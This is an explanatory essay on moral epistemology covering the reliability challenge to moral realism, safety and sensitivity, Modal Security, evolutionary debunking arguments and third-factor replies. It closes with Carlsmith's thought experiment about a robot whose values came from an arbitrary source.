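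The comparison with the norms of evidence damages Harman's argument most. His first premise is that we can have evidence only for the sorts of claim that help to explain our observations. But the premise is itself a claim about evidence, and it doesn't seem to help explain any observation. We could explain why philosophers accept it by describing their education and their admiration for science, just as he explains the onlooker's belief about the cat. If the premise were true without exception, we would have no evidence for it, and it would fail much as Ayer's criterion did.

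An error theorist like Streumer could accept this and deny that there are any truths about what people ought to believe. But then he could not say that Harman's argument gives anyone a reason to abandon their moral beliefs. Anyone who wants to keep the norms of evidence must allow that we can be justified in accepting some norms that explain nothing we observe. Sayre-McCord concludes that any quick dismissal of moral justification is almost certainly too quick, though he adds that moral claims might still fail to meet whatever standards the norms of evidence meet.

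There is some reason to think that moral claims might be testable by observation. A man who plans his life by reading tea leaves can discover that they keep predicting rain on days that turn out dry. We can also observe that people who look for evidence before they believe things tend to do better, although we have to rely on norms of evidence to interpret what we see. Moral principles can turn out badly too, but when the principle of saving the greater number did so in the case of the healthy patient, it conflicted only with another moral judgment.

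## Why our moral beliefs would match facts that do not cause them

Shafer-Landau concedes that moral facts do not cause anything, including our moral beliefs, but he thinks many of those beliefs are true. If he is right, many of our moral beliefs match facts that had no effect on them. The reliability challenge is the demand to explain this match. Philosophers first put it to people who believe that numbers exist.

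### From numbers to morals

In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf noticed a conflict between two attractive ideas. The first is that a sentence like "seven is odd" describes a number, which has no location and affects nothing. The second, a popular theory at the time, is that a person knows a fact only if it has a suitable causal connection with her belief. For example, a woman knows that a cat is on the mat because the cat causes her to see it. Numbers can't cause anything, so if both ideas are right, nobody knows that seven is odd. As Lutz notes in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, Benacerraf offered this as a puzzle for realists like himself. He did not conclude that mathematical knowledge is impossible.

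Hardly anyone now accepts the causal theory of knowledge. We know some things about tomorrow, though tomorrow's events cannot cause today's beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who invented the theory, never meant it to cover a priori knowledge. Since Shafer-Landau thinks we can know moral principles just by understanding and considering them, he could have ignored a challenge that depended on the causal theory.

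Hartry Field restated the problem in 1989 without relying on any theory of knowledge, as Clarke-Doane (2016) recounts in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* Field grants that numbers exist, that they obey the usual mathematical theories, and that we may have good reasons to believe in them. He then asks how our beliefs about such remote things reflect the facts so well. He says that if this appears impossible in principle to explain, that tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever our reasons for holding them. Similarly, he thinks we should accept only as a last resort someone's claim that nearly all his beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, if nothing connects him with what happens there.

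Field does not require mathematicians to have already explained why their beliefs are reliable. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work, and Clarke-Doane points out that this trust would have lost its justification only if an explanation had seemed impossible. The explanation also does not have to convince a sceptic. Biologists rely on observation when they explain why our eyes are reliable, and Field does not object to that.

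Enoch gave the best-known moral version of the challenge in *Taking Morality Seriously*. According to realists, the moral judgments we accept are very often true. Our judgments do not make the moral truths true and are not caused by them. Realists therefore seem unable to explain the striking correlation between our judgments and the moral truths.

Someone who presses this challenge can grant, for the sake of argument, that gratuitous cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and that we are now justified in believing it. Harman doubted that we had any evidence for such beliefs. Field's followers can allow that we have some, but think we lose our justification once we see that nothing could explain why the beliefs are true. That discovery would be an undercutting defeater, as learning about the red lamps is for the factory visitor.

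### A million to one

Suppose a man answers 20 yes-or-no moral questions by tossing a coin for each one. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers is entirely right, so he would get a perfect score about once in a million attempts. Realists do not claim that we would get a perfect score, but he would get even 15 or more answers right only about once in 48 attempts. If the moral facts have no influence on our beliefs, our chances may seem no better than his.

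The figure of one in a million assumes that each answer is as likely to be wrong as right, and that getting one right doesn't make the next more likely to be right. Moral beliefs are not independent in this way. Someone who thinks suffering is bad will probably condemn torturing prisoners, beating children and burning cats. If all 20 answers followed from a single principle, and we had an even chance of picking the right principle, we would have an even chance of getting every answer right or every answer wrong. A perfect score would still depend on luck, but on one lucky guess instead of 20.

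A better objection is that nobody picked our moral beliefs at random. Clarke-Doane asks what kind of probability the critic means. If he means how likely our beliefs are to be true given our evidence, he has assumed that our evidence for them is poor, which is what he was supposed to show. If he means an objective chance, like that of a coin landing heads, the probability that our beliefs are true may be high. A moral principle that could not have been false has a probability of 1. Our biology and history may also have made it nearly certain that we would believe it. If so, the probability that it is true and that we believe it is also close to 1.

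In any case, improbability alone would not be a problem for realists. In *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, Schechter lists the result of 20 coin tosses, an ordinary jumble of heads and tails. The chance of getting exactly that sequence was about one in a million, but it gives him no reason to doubt what he believes about coins. A hundred heads in a row would give him a reason, as would a hundred tosses that spelled out the opening of *Hamlet* in Morse code. He calls such results striking, meaning that they call for an explanation, while an equally improbable jumble does not.

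So the critic has to show that the match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts is striking, or find some other problem with it. One way to look for another problem is to ask what we would have believed if things had been different.

### Sensitivity and safety

A belief is *sensitive* if we would not have held it had it been false. It is *safe* if we could not easily have had a false belief on the matter. Both definitions cover only beliefs formed by the method we actually used. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. Her belief is still sensitive, because she formed it by looking at him and would have relied on his parents' word had he been ill.

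For a belief to be safe, the believer must not easily have been wrong about similar questions either. Suppose a diner works out tips by a bad rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. He could not easily have got that sum wrong, since the rule always gives the same answer to it. But he could easily have got a similar sum wrong, so Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, count his belief as unsafe.

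The belief that gratuitous cruelty is wrong does not seem sensitive to the moral facts. If cruelty had been all right, our parents would presumably still have taught us that it was wrong, and we would still have winced at the sight of it.

Clarke-Doane replies that there is no possible situation in which gratuitous cruelty is all right. Most philosophers think that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way too. So if an act is wrong, any possible act exactly like it in every non-moral respect is also wrong. Basic moral principles are therefore necessarily true if they are true at all. Philosophers usually judge a claim about what would have happened if something had been the case by looking at the possible situations most like ours in which it is the case. If there are no such situations, the standard theory counts the claim as true. It is therefore trivially true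 that if gratuitous cruelty had not been wrong, we would not have believed it was.

This may seem like a trick, and it would make any belief in a necessary truth sensitive, however foolishly someone arrived at it. Field objected that we can talk sensibly about what would follow if an axiom of mathematics were false, even if it couldn't be. Clarke-Doane has a second answer for those who agree with Field. If, impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a car did not make up a car, everything would look the same and we would still believe in cars. If this kind of insensitivity undermined our belief about cruelty, it would also undermine a driver's belief that she is sitting in a car, which nobody seriously doubts.

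Beliefs about particular acts are sensitive in a more ordinary way. If the senior academic at the party had not acted wrongly, he would most likely have said something kind instead, and the other guest would have noticed.

A belief can be unsafe because the facts could easily have been different while we went on believing the same thing, or because we could easily have believed something different while the facts stayed the same. If gratuitous cruelty is necessarily wrong, our belief that it is wrong cannot be unsafe in the first way, so the challenge must rest on whether we could easily have believed otherwise. Critics of realism often say that natural selection would have made us condemn certain things whether or not they were wrong. Clarke-Doane observes that this helps realists, because it suggests that we could not easily have had different beliefs about those things.

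Some philosophers question whether moral principles hold in every possible situation. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, for example, think these principles have only a special, normative kind of necessity, which might allow for situations in which they fail. But such situations would be very remote from ours, so a realist could still say that cruelty could not *easily* have been all right.

It is much less clear that all our moral beliefs are safe. A child with much the same feelings as ours, brought up in a slave-owning society, could easily have come to think that cruelty to slaves was acceptable. Clarke-Doane and Baras allow that if the history behind our beliefs could easily have been different, we have reason to doubt that they are safe. They quote Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, who argue that the same process of cultural selection can easily lead to very different moral systems.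 Perhaps almost any human society would have condemned gratuitous cruelty to its own members, while its views on euthanasia or the treatment of foreigners could easily have been different. Historians and anthropologists can help to find out which beliefs are fragile, but we can't identify them just from the fact that wrongness causes nothing.

### Whether safe and sensitive beliefs can still lose their support

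Clarke-Doane thinks that evidence can undermine a belief only by giving us reason to doubt that it is safe or sensitive. He calls this principle Modal Security. Suppose you learn that you took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a certain claim or its opposite. This undermines your belief because you could easily have ended up believing the opposite. But if we learn that moral facts do not explain our moral beliefs, we learn nothing about how easily those beliefs could have been false. So if Modal Security is right, this discovery can't undermine them.

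Clarke-Doane and Baras consider a student called Sara, who has always thought that incest is wrong even when it harms nobody. She takes an ethics course, finds that she can think of no reason for her view, and gives it up. Her belief loses its support, apparently without any question about its safety or sensitivity. They reply that Sara's discovery does bear on safety, even if she would never put it like that, because believing things for no reason is a very unsafe way to form beliefs.

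Clarke-Doane argues only that if our moral beliefs are true, they may well be safe and sensitive. A theologian who thinks that God exists necessarily, and that he himself could not easily have lost his faith, can say the same about his own beliefs. Field's challenge grants that our moral beliefs are true, so Clarke-Doane's argument is a fair answer to it, but the theologian's version would not reassure anyone who was already wondering whether he was right.

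In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020), Korman and Locke argue that a belief can lose its support even when the believer's own views imply that it is safe and sensitive. The belief of the woman whose hypnotist tossed a coin was unsafe, so they describe a case without a coin. Jack believes that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, because some Martians told him so. He then learns that the Martians have never done any physics and said it only because they like the sound of the word "proton". A deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else.

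Jack might defend his belief as follows. Protons cause such streaks as a matter of natural law, so this could not easily have been otherwise. Given what Martians are like, he could not easily have believed otherwise either. So his belief is safe. This is clearly a bad defense. Korman and Locke think that what undermined his belief was simply learning that he held it for reasons that had nothing to do with what causes the streaks. If so, realists who admit that moral facts have nothing to do with our moral beliefs are in the same position.

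Clarke-Doane has an answer that might work for Jack. He considers a machine that sorts logical arguments into valid and invalid but got stuck on "valid" for its last five verdicts. Even if those five arguments could not have been invalid, the machine could easily have been given invalid ones, and it would have called them valid too. So its verdicts are unsafe when we take similar questions into account. Likewise, Jack believed whatever the Martians told him, and they could easily have told him a falsehood about another word they liked.

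A harder case is that of Neora, who finds it intuitively obvious that there is an all-powerful deity. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation, whose designers could produce conscious inhabitants only by giving them a strong disposition to believe in such a deity. She could not have existed without this disposition, and she thinks that if there is an all-powerful deity, hardly anything could have prevented its existence. Given what she thinks, her belief is safe, but she would surely be irrational to keep it. Clarke-Doane could reply that her method also covers other religious questions, which she could easily have got wrong. But the designers gave her only this one belief, and there is no settled way of saying where one method ends and another begins.

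In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking* (2023), Korman and Locke add that realists have to use moral beliefs to show that their moral beliefs are safe. To argue that we could not easily have been wrong about cruelty, a realist assumes that cruelty is wrong and would have been wrong in any situation that could easily have come about. If learning that moral facts do not explain our beliefs undermines that assumption, it also undermines the conclusion that the belief is safe. Critics can therefore accept a weak form of Modal Security, on which evidence that undermines a belief must also leave us unjustified in thinking it safe and sensitive. A stronger form, which requires positive evidence that the belief is unsafe or insensitive, would protect realists, but Korman and Locke think it has counterexamples, including one that Clarke-Doane and Baras devised themselves.

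This shows that the weak principle cannot save moral beliefs from the challenge if learning about the missing explanation undermines them. Korman and Locke assume here that it does, and they rely on cases like those of Jack and Neora to support that assumption.

### What sort of explanation knowledge requires

To support their argument, Korman and Locke suggest a general rule that a belief about some subject is in trouble if the person who holds it thinks that no facts about that subject explain it or are explained by it. A simpler rule, to give up any belief that neither explains nor is explained by the particular fact it is about, would be too strict. A woman who sees a fire in the grate can rightly believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, although the smoke does not explain her belief. Her belief is not in trouble under Korman and Locke's rule, because her past experience of smoke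 and chimneys helps to explain it.

A realist who thinks moral facts explain none of our moral beliefs would fail this test. But it is hard to say what a belief is about. If the belief that the sun will set in the west tonight is about the future, it fails too, because no future facts explain it. Korman and Locke admit that they still need an account of what beliefs are about. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* finds a narrow reading of their rule implausible and argues that non-naturalists can satisfy a wide one.

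Lutz proposes a condition on knowledge instead. In one example, a hypnotist gives Connie a disposition to believe, whenever she hears a bell, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The hypnotist picked this claim at random and thinks it is false. The disposition can only lead Connie to this one belief, which is necessarily true, so her belief is safe and sensitive. But it still seems to be true by accident. Someone might object that the hypnotist could easily have picked a falsehood. Lutz replies that this concerns how Connie acquired her method, not how the method works.

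Lutz concludes that if we know a fact without inferring it, our belief must rest on experiences or other states of mind that the fact itself explains. He thinks a common cause is not enough, because the Big Bang links every belief with every fact. The woman by the fire needs no direct link with the smoke, because she infers that it is there. Our beliefs about moral principles that we know just by thinking about them would need a direct link with those principles, and on a non-naturalist view they can't have one. Shafer-Landau might hope that the moral fixed points are an exception, since facts about our concepts can help to make up our states of mind. But Lutz points out that on Shafer-Landau's view concepts exist outside anyone's mind, so they are just as hard to reach as the moral facts.

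Even if Lutz is right about knowledge, it doesn't follow that our moral beliefs are unjustified. To reach that conclusion, he relies on the principle that if you learn that your belief fails to meet some condition on knowledge, you are no longer justified in holding it. Schechter thinks this principle is false. Suppose you hear that everyone in the room who has a justified true belief about the weather has it only by the kind of luck that rules out knowledge. This gives you no reason to think that your own belief is false or badly supported, so you have no reason to drop it. Schechter adds that realists could accept having justified true moral beliefs that fall short of knowledge. That would be a loss for Shafer-Landau, who set out to explain moral knowledge, but he would not have to stop believing that cruelty is wrong.

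### The challenge as a cost

Nobody has yet established Field's claim that a match we cannot explain would take away our justification. The cases of Jack and Neora give it some support, but it still needs a principle that condemns their beliefs without also condemning beliefs about smoke and sunsets. Schechter defends a more modest version of the challenge, and it survives these objections better than the others do:

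1. It counts against a theory if it leaves no plausible explanation for some striking fact.
2. Realists hold that our moral beliefs are true far more often than chance would predict.
3. If realism is true, this is a striking fact.
4. Realism leaves no plausible explanation for it.
5. So there is a cost to accepting realism.

This objection does not depend on safety, sensitivity or a theory of knowledge. Lutz thinks it is really an objection to a theory for leaving something unexplained, rather than an objection about knowledge. He compares it to the complaint that non-naturalists cannot explain why acts that are alike in every other way must be alike morally. He seems right, but explaining too little still counts against a theory.

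Baras rejects the first premise because he doubts that we need the distinction between striking and ordinary facts. He thinks we can account for most of the examples by ordinary reasoning about probabilities. A run of a hundred heads, for instance, would be much more likely if someone had tampered with the coin. Schechter admits that he has no general theory of what makes a fact striking.

Other realists deny the fourth premise. They explain our moral beliefs by history and psychology, explain the moral truths by their necessity, and combine the two explanations. But suppose a dream led the man with beliefs about the Nepalese village to think it has a blue well, and it does have one because the villagers like blue. We now know why he has this belief and why it is true, but not why he keeps getting things right.

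Schechter distinguishes two questions about our reliability. The first is how our way of forming moral beliefs produces true ones, which is fairly easy to answer. Perhaps the guest at the party has some implicit grasp of the principle that it is wrong to cause suffering for fun, and applies it to what she sees. The second, harder question is how people came to have minds that use correct principles rather than others, given that the moral facts neither put those principles there nor were created by them.

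Realists can use their moral beliefs to explain why those beliefs match the moral facts, just as biologists use their eyes to study eyesight. But they cannot explain the match by arguing that, since our moral beliefs are reliable, some explanation must exist. If an oracle with an excellent record announced that our moral beliefs were reliable, we would have good evidence that they were, but their reliability would be as puzzling as before.

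The puzzle counts more heavily against realism the more often realists think we are right about morality, and the larger and more varied the group they mean by "we." A realist who claims only that most people are right about cruelty and a few similar things has less to explain than one who thinks we are right about most things. How much the puzzle counts against realism also depends on the alternatives. Constructivists can explain the match much more easily, and error theorists have no match to explain.

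Schechter is more tempted by robust realism than by any other view in metaethics, and he allows that its merits might outweigh this drawback. He still thinks realists should look for a third-factor explanation, in which the same thing accounts for both our moral beliefs and their truth, but none he has seen satisfies him.

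## Whether evolution undermines moral knowledge

The reliability challenge is to explain why our moral beliefs would match moral facts that did not cause them. Evolutionary arguments add a claim about what did cause those beliefs. Perhaps people condemn cruelty and care for their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If so, we can explain why people hold these beliefs without supposing that they are true.

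Charles Darwin noticed in 1871 that our moral beliefs could easily have been different. In a passage Vavova quotes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, he imagines people evolving under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. A philosopher among these creatures might well find it self-evident that sisters should kill their brothers.

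### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, made this worry into an argument against anyone who believes in stance-independent truths about value. Her target includes truths about what is good for a person as well as truths about right and wrong. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
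2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the stance-independent truths about value or that it has some relation to them.
3. If it has none, our judgments about value are probably mostly false, unless an astonishing coincidence has made them true.
4. If it has some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
5. But that is a scientific hypothesis, and a worse one than a rival that never mentions such truths.
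6. So realists have no acceptable account of how evolution is related to the truth about value.

Street supports premise 1 by pointing to patterns in human values. People nearly everywhere think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and that they should repay a kindness. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures who did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

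She thinks that people inherit basic tendencies rather than moral principles. Selection worked on much older tendencies that need no language, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and these later influenced what people judged on reflection. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends mostly on upbringing and culture. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's young, and our considered morality would probably have been different too. She admits that the details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on something like this being true.

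To support premise 3, Street imagines setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that people also reflect on their values, which is like having a compass. Street replies that we can assess one value only by relying on others. If selection has distorted all of them, we are checking distorted judgments against one another.

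The rival hypothesis in premise 5 is that value judgments helped our ancestors by linking their circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. A mother who thought she ought to feed her baby would feed it, and the baby would be more likely to survive. To explain this, we don't need to assume that she really ought to have fed it. By contrast, Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured the giraffe's long neck.

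Street thinks her hypothesis is simpler, clearer and more informative than Parfit's. Noticing a fire helps an animal survive because fires burn, but an irreducibly normative truth can't physically harm an animal, so it is unclear how noticing one would help. Her hypothesis also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, even though many of them now think this is wrong. Parfit's hypothesis cannot explain this tendency by saying that the judgment behind it is true.

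Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to such theories are all flawed. The objection about simplicity seems weak against someone who already has other grounds for believing in moral truths. But it is hard to see how Shafer-Landau could answer the objection about clarity while holding that moral facts cause nothing, since such facts could not have helped anyone survive.

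Naturalists seem better placed to answer the evolutionary challenge. If wrongness just is some natural property, such as causing needless suffering, our ancestors might have benefited from noticing it. Street replies that we would have to use our existing values to work out which natural property wrongness is, and those values are open to the same challenge.

Another possibility is that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability. People can do astrophysics, though nobody thinks natural selection favoured that skill. Street answers that grasping stance-independent values would require a highly specialized ability, which could no more arise by accident than the human eye could. This answer is convincing if moral insight resembles an extra sense, but less so if people know moral principles by understanding them, because they might then use the same general ability they use in mathematics.

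### Giving up realism or suspending belief

Street argues that realism leads to the conclusion that most of our judgments about value are mistaken. She finds this far-fetched and concludes that realism is false, not that we should stop believing that children matter. As a constructivist, she thinks truths about value depend on our evaluative attitudes, which evolution helped give us, so it is no coincidence that our attitudes fit those truths.

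Richard Joyce draws a different conclusion. Shafer-Landau (2012) explains it in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* with Joyce's example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo and forget that they took it. If a woman who believes he lost learns that she may have taken the pill, she has no new reason to think he won, but she should suspend judgment until she finds evidence. Joyce thinks we should likewise suspend our moral beliefs if evolution may have given them to us regardless of whether they are true.

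Street gives up stance-independence to save moral knowledge, while Joyce thinks our moral beliefs have lost their justification. His advice to suspend judgment would be hard to follow, since someone with no view on whether cruelty is wrong would still have to decide how to treat other people. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* summarizes a dissertation that defends evolutionary arguments against robust realism and ends with the question of how people should deliberate if those arguments succeed.

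Shafer-Landau objects that Joyce relies on the fact that we can't rule out a suspicious origin for our moral beliefs. We also can't rule out that a manipulative neuroscientist gave us nearly all our beliefs, but hardly anyone thinks we should therefore suspend judgment about everything. This is a good reply to an argument from mere possibility, but it would not help against strong evidence that our moral beliefs do have a suspicious evolutionary origin.

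He also wonders why Street's preference for constructivism is not itself a product of evolution. Street had considered a similar objection and replied that an alien with completely different values could accept her theory for the same reasons she does, so those reasons don't depend on human values. The alien would still need to share our views about what counts as good evidence, but she thinks her argument can be extended to realism about what counts as good evidence too.

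### Third-factor explanations

Some realists accept that selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, and deny that this leaves only coincidence. Two clocks can agree although neither affects the other, because the same clockmaker set them both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, looks for a similar explanation of the correlation between our normative beliefs and the normative truths, and calls it a pre-established harmony. His proposal has roughly these steps:

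1. Survival, or whatever else selection "aims" at, is at least somewhat good.
2. So it is good, other things being equal, to act in ways that promote it.
3. Creatures who believe that such actions are good are more likely to perform them, so selection favours this belief.
4. So selection tends to favour true beliefs about the goodness of these actions.

On this account, survival is the third factor. Selection favours beliefs that promote survival, and because survival is good, many of those beliefs are true. This holds even though the goodness of survival did not cause anyone's beliefs and nobody's beliefs made survival good.

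Enoch can say that evolution gave us a reasonable starting point, which people have improved by reasoning. He doesn't have to say that survival is the greatest good, or that evolution left us with no mistakes. But if the moral facts don't influence our reasoning, it is unclear why reasoning would take us from roughly the right beliefs to exactly the right ones. Several incompatible moralities could all be coherent and give some weight to survival.

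Erik Wielenberg proposed a third-factor explanation of beliefs about rights. He holds that certain cognitive capacities are enough to give a creature moral rights, and that no creature can think about rights without those capacities. So if a woman believes that she has rights, she must have the capacities, and her belief is true. Since evolution produced the capacities, it helps explain both the belief and its truth.

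Wielenberg's explanation leaves less room for error than Enoch's, because nobody who lacked rights could believe she had them. But it covers much less of morality. A woman who believes she has rights may also believe that they include a right not to be enslaved, or that a baby who can't think about rights has them too. Her ability to think about rights doesn't show that either of these further beliefs is correct.

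Knut Skarsaune starts instead from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this is true, selection has pushed us towards some true beliefs, since creatures who sought pleasure and avoided pain did better. If it is false, our values are badly mistaken, and Skarsaune thinks a realist should accept that. So realists can give a consistent answer in either case, but someone who wants to know whether to trust her values still has to find out whether the claim is true.

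Street thinks pain is a poor example for realists. Suppose a drug makes a patient enjoy the sensation from his broken leg. He may still want the leg to heal so that he can walk, but he no longer seems to have any reason to stop the sensation itself. If the realist answers that the sensation is no longer pain because the patient doesn't mind it, then whether it is bad depends on the patient's attitude. The realist can still say that sensations people mind are bad for them, and that no one's attitude makes this true. But we would expect evolution to make us believe that claim about value too.

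### Whether these explanations assume what they should prove

Enoch assumes that survival is good, Wielenberg assumes that certain capacities give people rights, and Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good. Vavova reports that Street calls such replies "trivially question-begging", because they rely on the kind of belief that Street questions.

The worry about explanations like Enoch's is that the hive-bee philosopher could give one too. She could say that whatever serves the hive is good, that killing brothers serves it, and that selection therefore led her species to the truth about it. We think the good of a hive could not justify the killing, but Enoch's method gives her as much reassurance as it gives us. Enoch admits that a miracle remains, because it is lucky that what selection favours is good. He thinks one such coincidence is less of a problem for realists than a separate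 one for each moral belief.

Realists reply that we can't defend perception without relying on perception either. Most people would say our eyes must be fairly reliable because animals that misjudged cliffs and predators tended to die. Shafer-Landau points out that we know this only because we trusted our senses about cliffs, predators and dead animals. If we may use some perceptual beliefs to defend perception, he thinks we should also be able to use some moral beliefs to defend whatever abilities and processes produce our moral beliefs.

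Moral belief still differs from perception. Street says that the best explanation of why animals came to notice predators has to mention real predators, whereas we can explain why parents value their children without assuming that children are valuable. Once we trust our senses, we can find out how light from a lion reaches the eye and leads someone to believe that a lion is there. Enoch's explanation includes nothing comparable, even if we grant that survival is good, because on his view the goodness of survival never affects anyone. So the comparison with perception shows that it can be reasonable to rely on beliefs we can't independently prove, but not that it remains reasonable after we learn something that counts against their source.

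Shafer-Landau largely concedes this. He imagines someone who has just stopped spinning in circles and is still dizzy. It seems to her that west is on her left, but this can't restore her confidence in her sense of direction, because that sense is what she doubts. She needs something like a landmark. He thinks people who are unsure whether the evolutionary argument works are in a similar position, and that they can't legitimately appeal to the goodness of survival to reassure themselves. On his view, they can use third-factor explanations only once they have found some other fault in the argument.

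Replying to Andrew Moon in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) concludes that Moon's version of the third-factor reply is valid only given externalism about defeaters. This is roughly the view that whether a belief loses its support can depend on facts outside the believer's perspective. On this view, our moral beliefs might keep their support because survival really is good, but that is little help to someone deciding whether to keep believing that survival is good.

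### Which premises Shafer-Landau rejects

Shafer-Landau therefore looks for other faults in the argument. He begins by restating it more carefully than he thinks its defenders have done.

| Step | His response |
|---|---|
| If realism is true, and evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties so that they favour some moral beliefs over others, it would be a massive coincidence if those faculties were reliable. | Nobody has given an adequate reason to accept this. |
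| If it would be a massive coincidence, and nothing independent confirms that they are reliable, we have decisive reason to think they are unreliable. | Plausible |
| Nothing independent of our moral beliefs can confirm that they are reliable. | Plausible, but perhaps false |
| Evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties in this way. | Far from well confirmed |
| So if realism is true, we have decisive reason to think our moral faculties are unreliable. | Not established |
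| If we have such a reason, and can see that we do, then we have no moral knowledge. | Accepted |

Critics of evolutionary arguments against moral knowledge generally take the evolutionary story for granted, as Isserow observes in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, but Shafer-Landau has doubts about evolution's influence. He points out that many reasonable moral beliefs don't look useful for reproduction, such as that we should be kind to small animals, care about distant peoples and speak truth to power. If these beliefs came from somewhere else, we could use them to check the beliefs that evolution did influence.

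A critic could say that these beliefs grew out of sympathy and reciprocity, which were useful. He replies that the critic would need to show this for each belief. If she attributes useful beliefs to evolution because they are useful, and the others to evolution anyway, nothing could count against her claim. But Street's first premise is only that evolution's influence was enormous, so a few moral beliefs from other sources would not refute it.

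Shafer-Landau adds that selection at most inclines us towards certain beliefs, which we can then question, whereas Joyce's pill fixes a belief completely. Abolitionists in the American South overcame the influence of their society, and he sees no reason to think that evolutionary influences are harder to correct. Street could answer that the abolitionists corrected one set of values by relying on others, such as sympathy for people in pain, and that evolution influenced those too.

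Finding moral beliefs that evolution did not influence might not help the realist much. Street says that she could construct a similar dilemma from any cause that shaped our values extensively enough, so hers is not really about Darwin. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, agrees that the strongest empirical case against realism has to draw on sources besides evolution. If a historian could explain concern for distant peoples by trade, religion and the printing press, a realist would still have to say how that explanation relates to moral truth.

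Shafer-Landau also considers an argument that our moral beliefs have a complete set of causes, of whatever kind, that does not include moral facts. He thinks that even this would not make true moral beliefs a massive coincidence, because we know other things that don't cause our beliefs about them. For example, people know by thinking about it that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. He argues that if a complete physical explanation of our beliefs ruled out such knowledge, it would also rule out knowledge of mathematics and philosophy, including the philosophy in the evolutionary arguments.

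More surprisingly, he suggests that non-naturalists might reconsider whether moral facts are causes. A desire can cause an action even if brain events are enough to determine it, and perhaps moral facts can cause moral beliefs in the same way. He doesn't defend this idea in detail, but it would answer the problem directly, since our moral beliefs would then be responses to the moral facts.

He also suggests how we might independently confirm that our moral faculties are reliable. Perhaps we know moral principles through the same ability we use to learn about colours and numbers. If so, its success with those other subjects would be the landmark the dizzy woman needed, because it would give us some reason to trust the ability in ethics without assuming that any moral belief is true. He admits that it is an open question whether this strategy will work. One reason for doubt is that a coherent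 fanatic can be very good at mathematics, so a realist would have to show that the fanatic is not using the same ability when he reflects on morality.

Shafer-Landau claims that nobody has shown that evolution probably left us with unreliable moral faculties. He doesn't claim to have shown that they are probably reliable. Since even his opponents allow that many moral beliefs are reasonable to begin with, he thinks we may keep those beliefs.

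### How much we may assume

Vavova also thinks that the critics have to prove their case, and doubts that they can. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (Vavova 2014) distinguishes several quite different arguments that philosophers have called evolutionary debunking.

Some critics say we have no good reason to think our moral beliefs are true, if a good reason has to be independent of everything they have called into question. Vavova answers that by this standard we have no good reason to trust our senses either. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside all the senses at once, we have nothing left to test them with. The standard would lead to a general scepticism that has nothing to do with evolution, and would undermine the critic's evidence for evolution too.

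The critic could claim instead that evolution gives us a good reason to think our moral beliefs are *mistaken*. To support this, she needs to show that the beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones. Vavova gives the example of racism. It may have been useful to distrust people who looked different. We conclude that evolution led us astray because we believe that racial discrimination is wrong, which is itself a moral belief.

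A critic who argues that evolution undermines moral knowledge faces a dilemma. If she lets us rely on some moral beliefs, we can rely on the belief that pain is bad and survival is good, and conclude that evolution led us to many true moral beliefs. If she doesn't, then for all we know morality is about exactly the things that selection favours, and she has no evidence that we are mistaken. The problem is worse if she attacks all our beliefs about reasons, including reasons for belief, because she is then offering us a reason to doubt them while telling us not to trust our judgments about what counts as a reason.

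The critic might answer that she doesn't have to know the moral truth to see that a belief has a bad source. Shafer-Landau describes a man who says that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans. Once we learn that he assumed the number was the same as the American trade deficit, we can dismiss his figure without counting any fish. Vavova could reply that we already know enough about fish and trade to see that they are unrelated, whereas the critic has asked us to set aside everything we believe about morality. The disagreement is about how much we need to know about a subject before we can tell that a source of beliefs is unrelated to it.

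### A robot with a sealed envelope

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Rosie, a robot in a simulation. Her purpose is to make the world as good as possible according to a formula in a sealed envelope outside the simulation, and nobody knows what the formula is. Rosie's maker tells her that he chose her values by asking a politician what reminded her of apple pie. The politician mentioned helium, so Rosie feels strongly that making helium is worthwhile. She now has a causal explanation of her values that doesn't involve the envelope's contents.

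Carlsmith thinks Rosie obviously has no idea what the envelope says. Reflecting on her values would only make her love helium more consistently. She could offer a third-factor explanation, that the envelope favours helium and so her maker's method happened to give her the right values, but nobody would find this reassuring. Learning that neither the envelope's message nor her values could have been different wouldn't help either. Her beliefs might then count as safe if they were true, but she would still have no reason to think they were.

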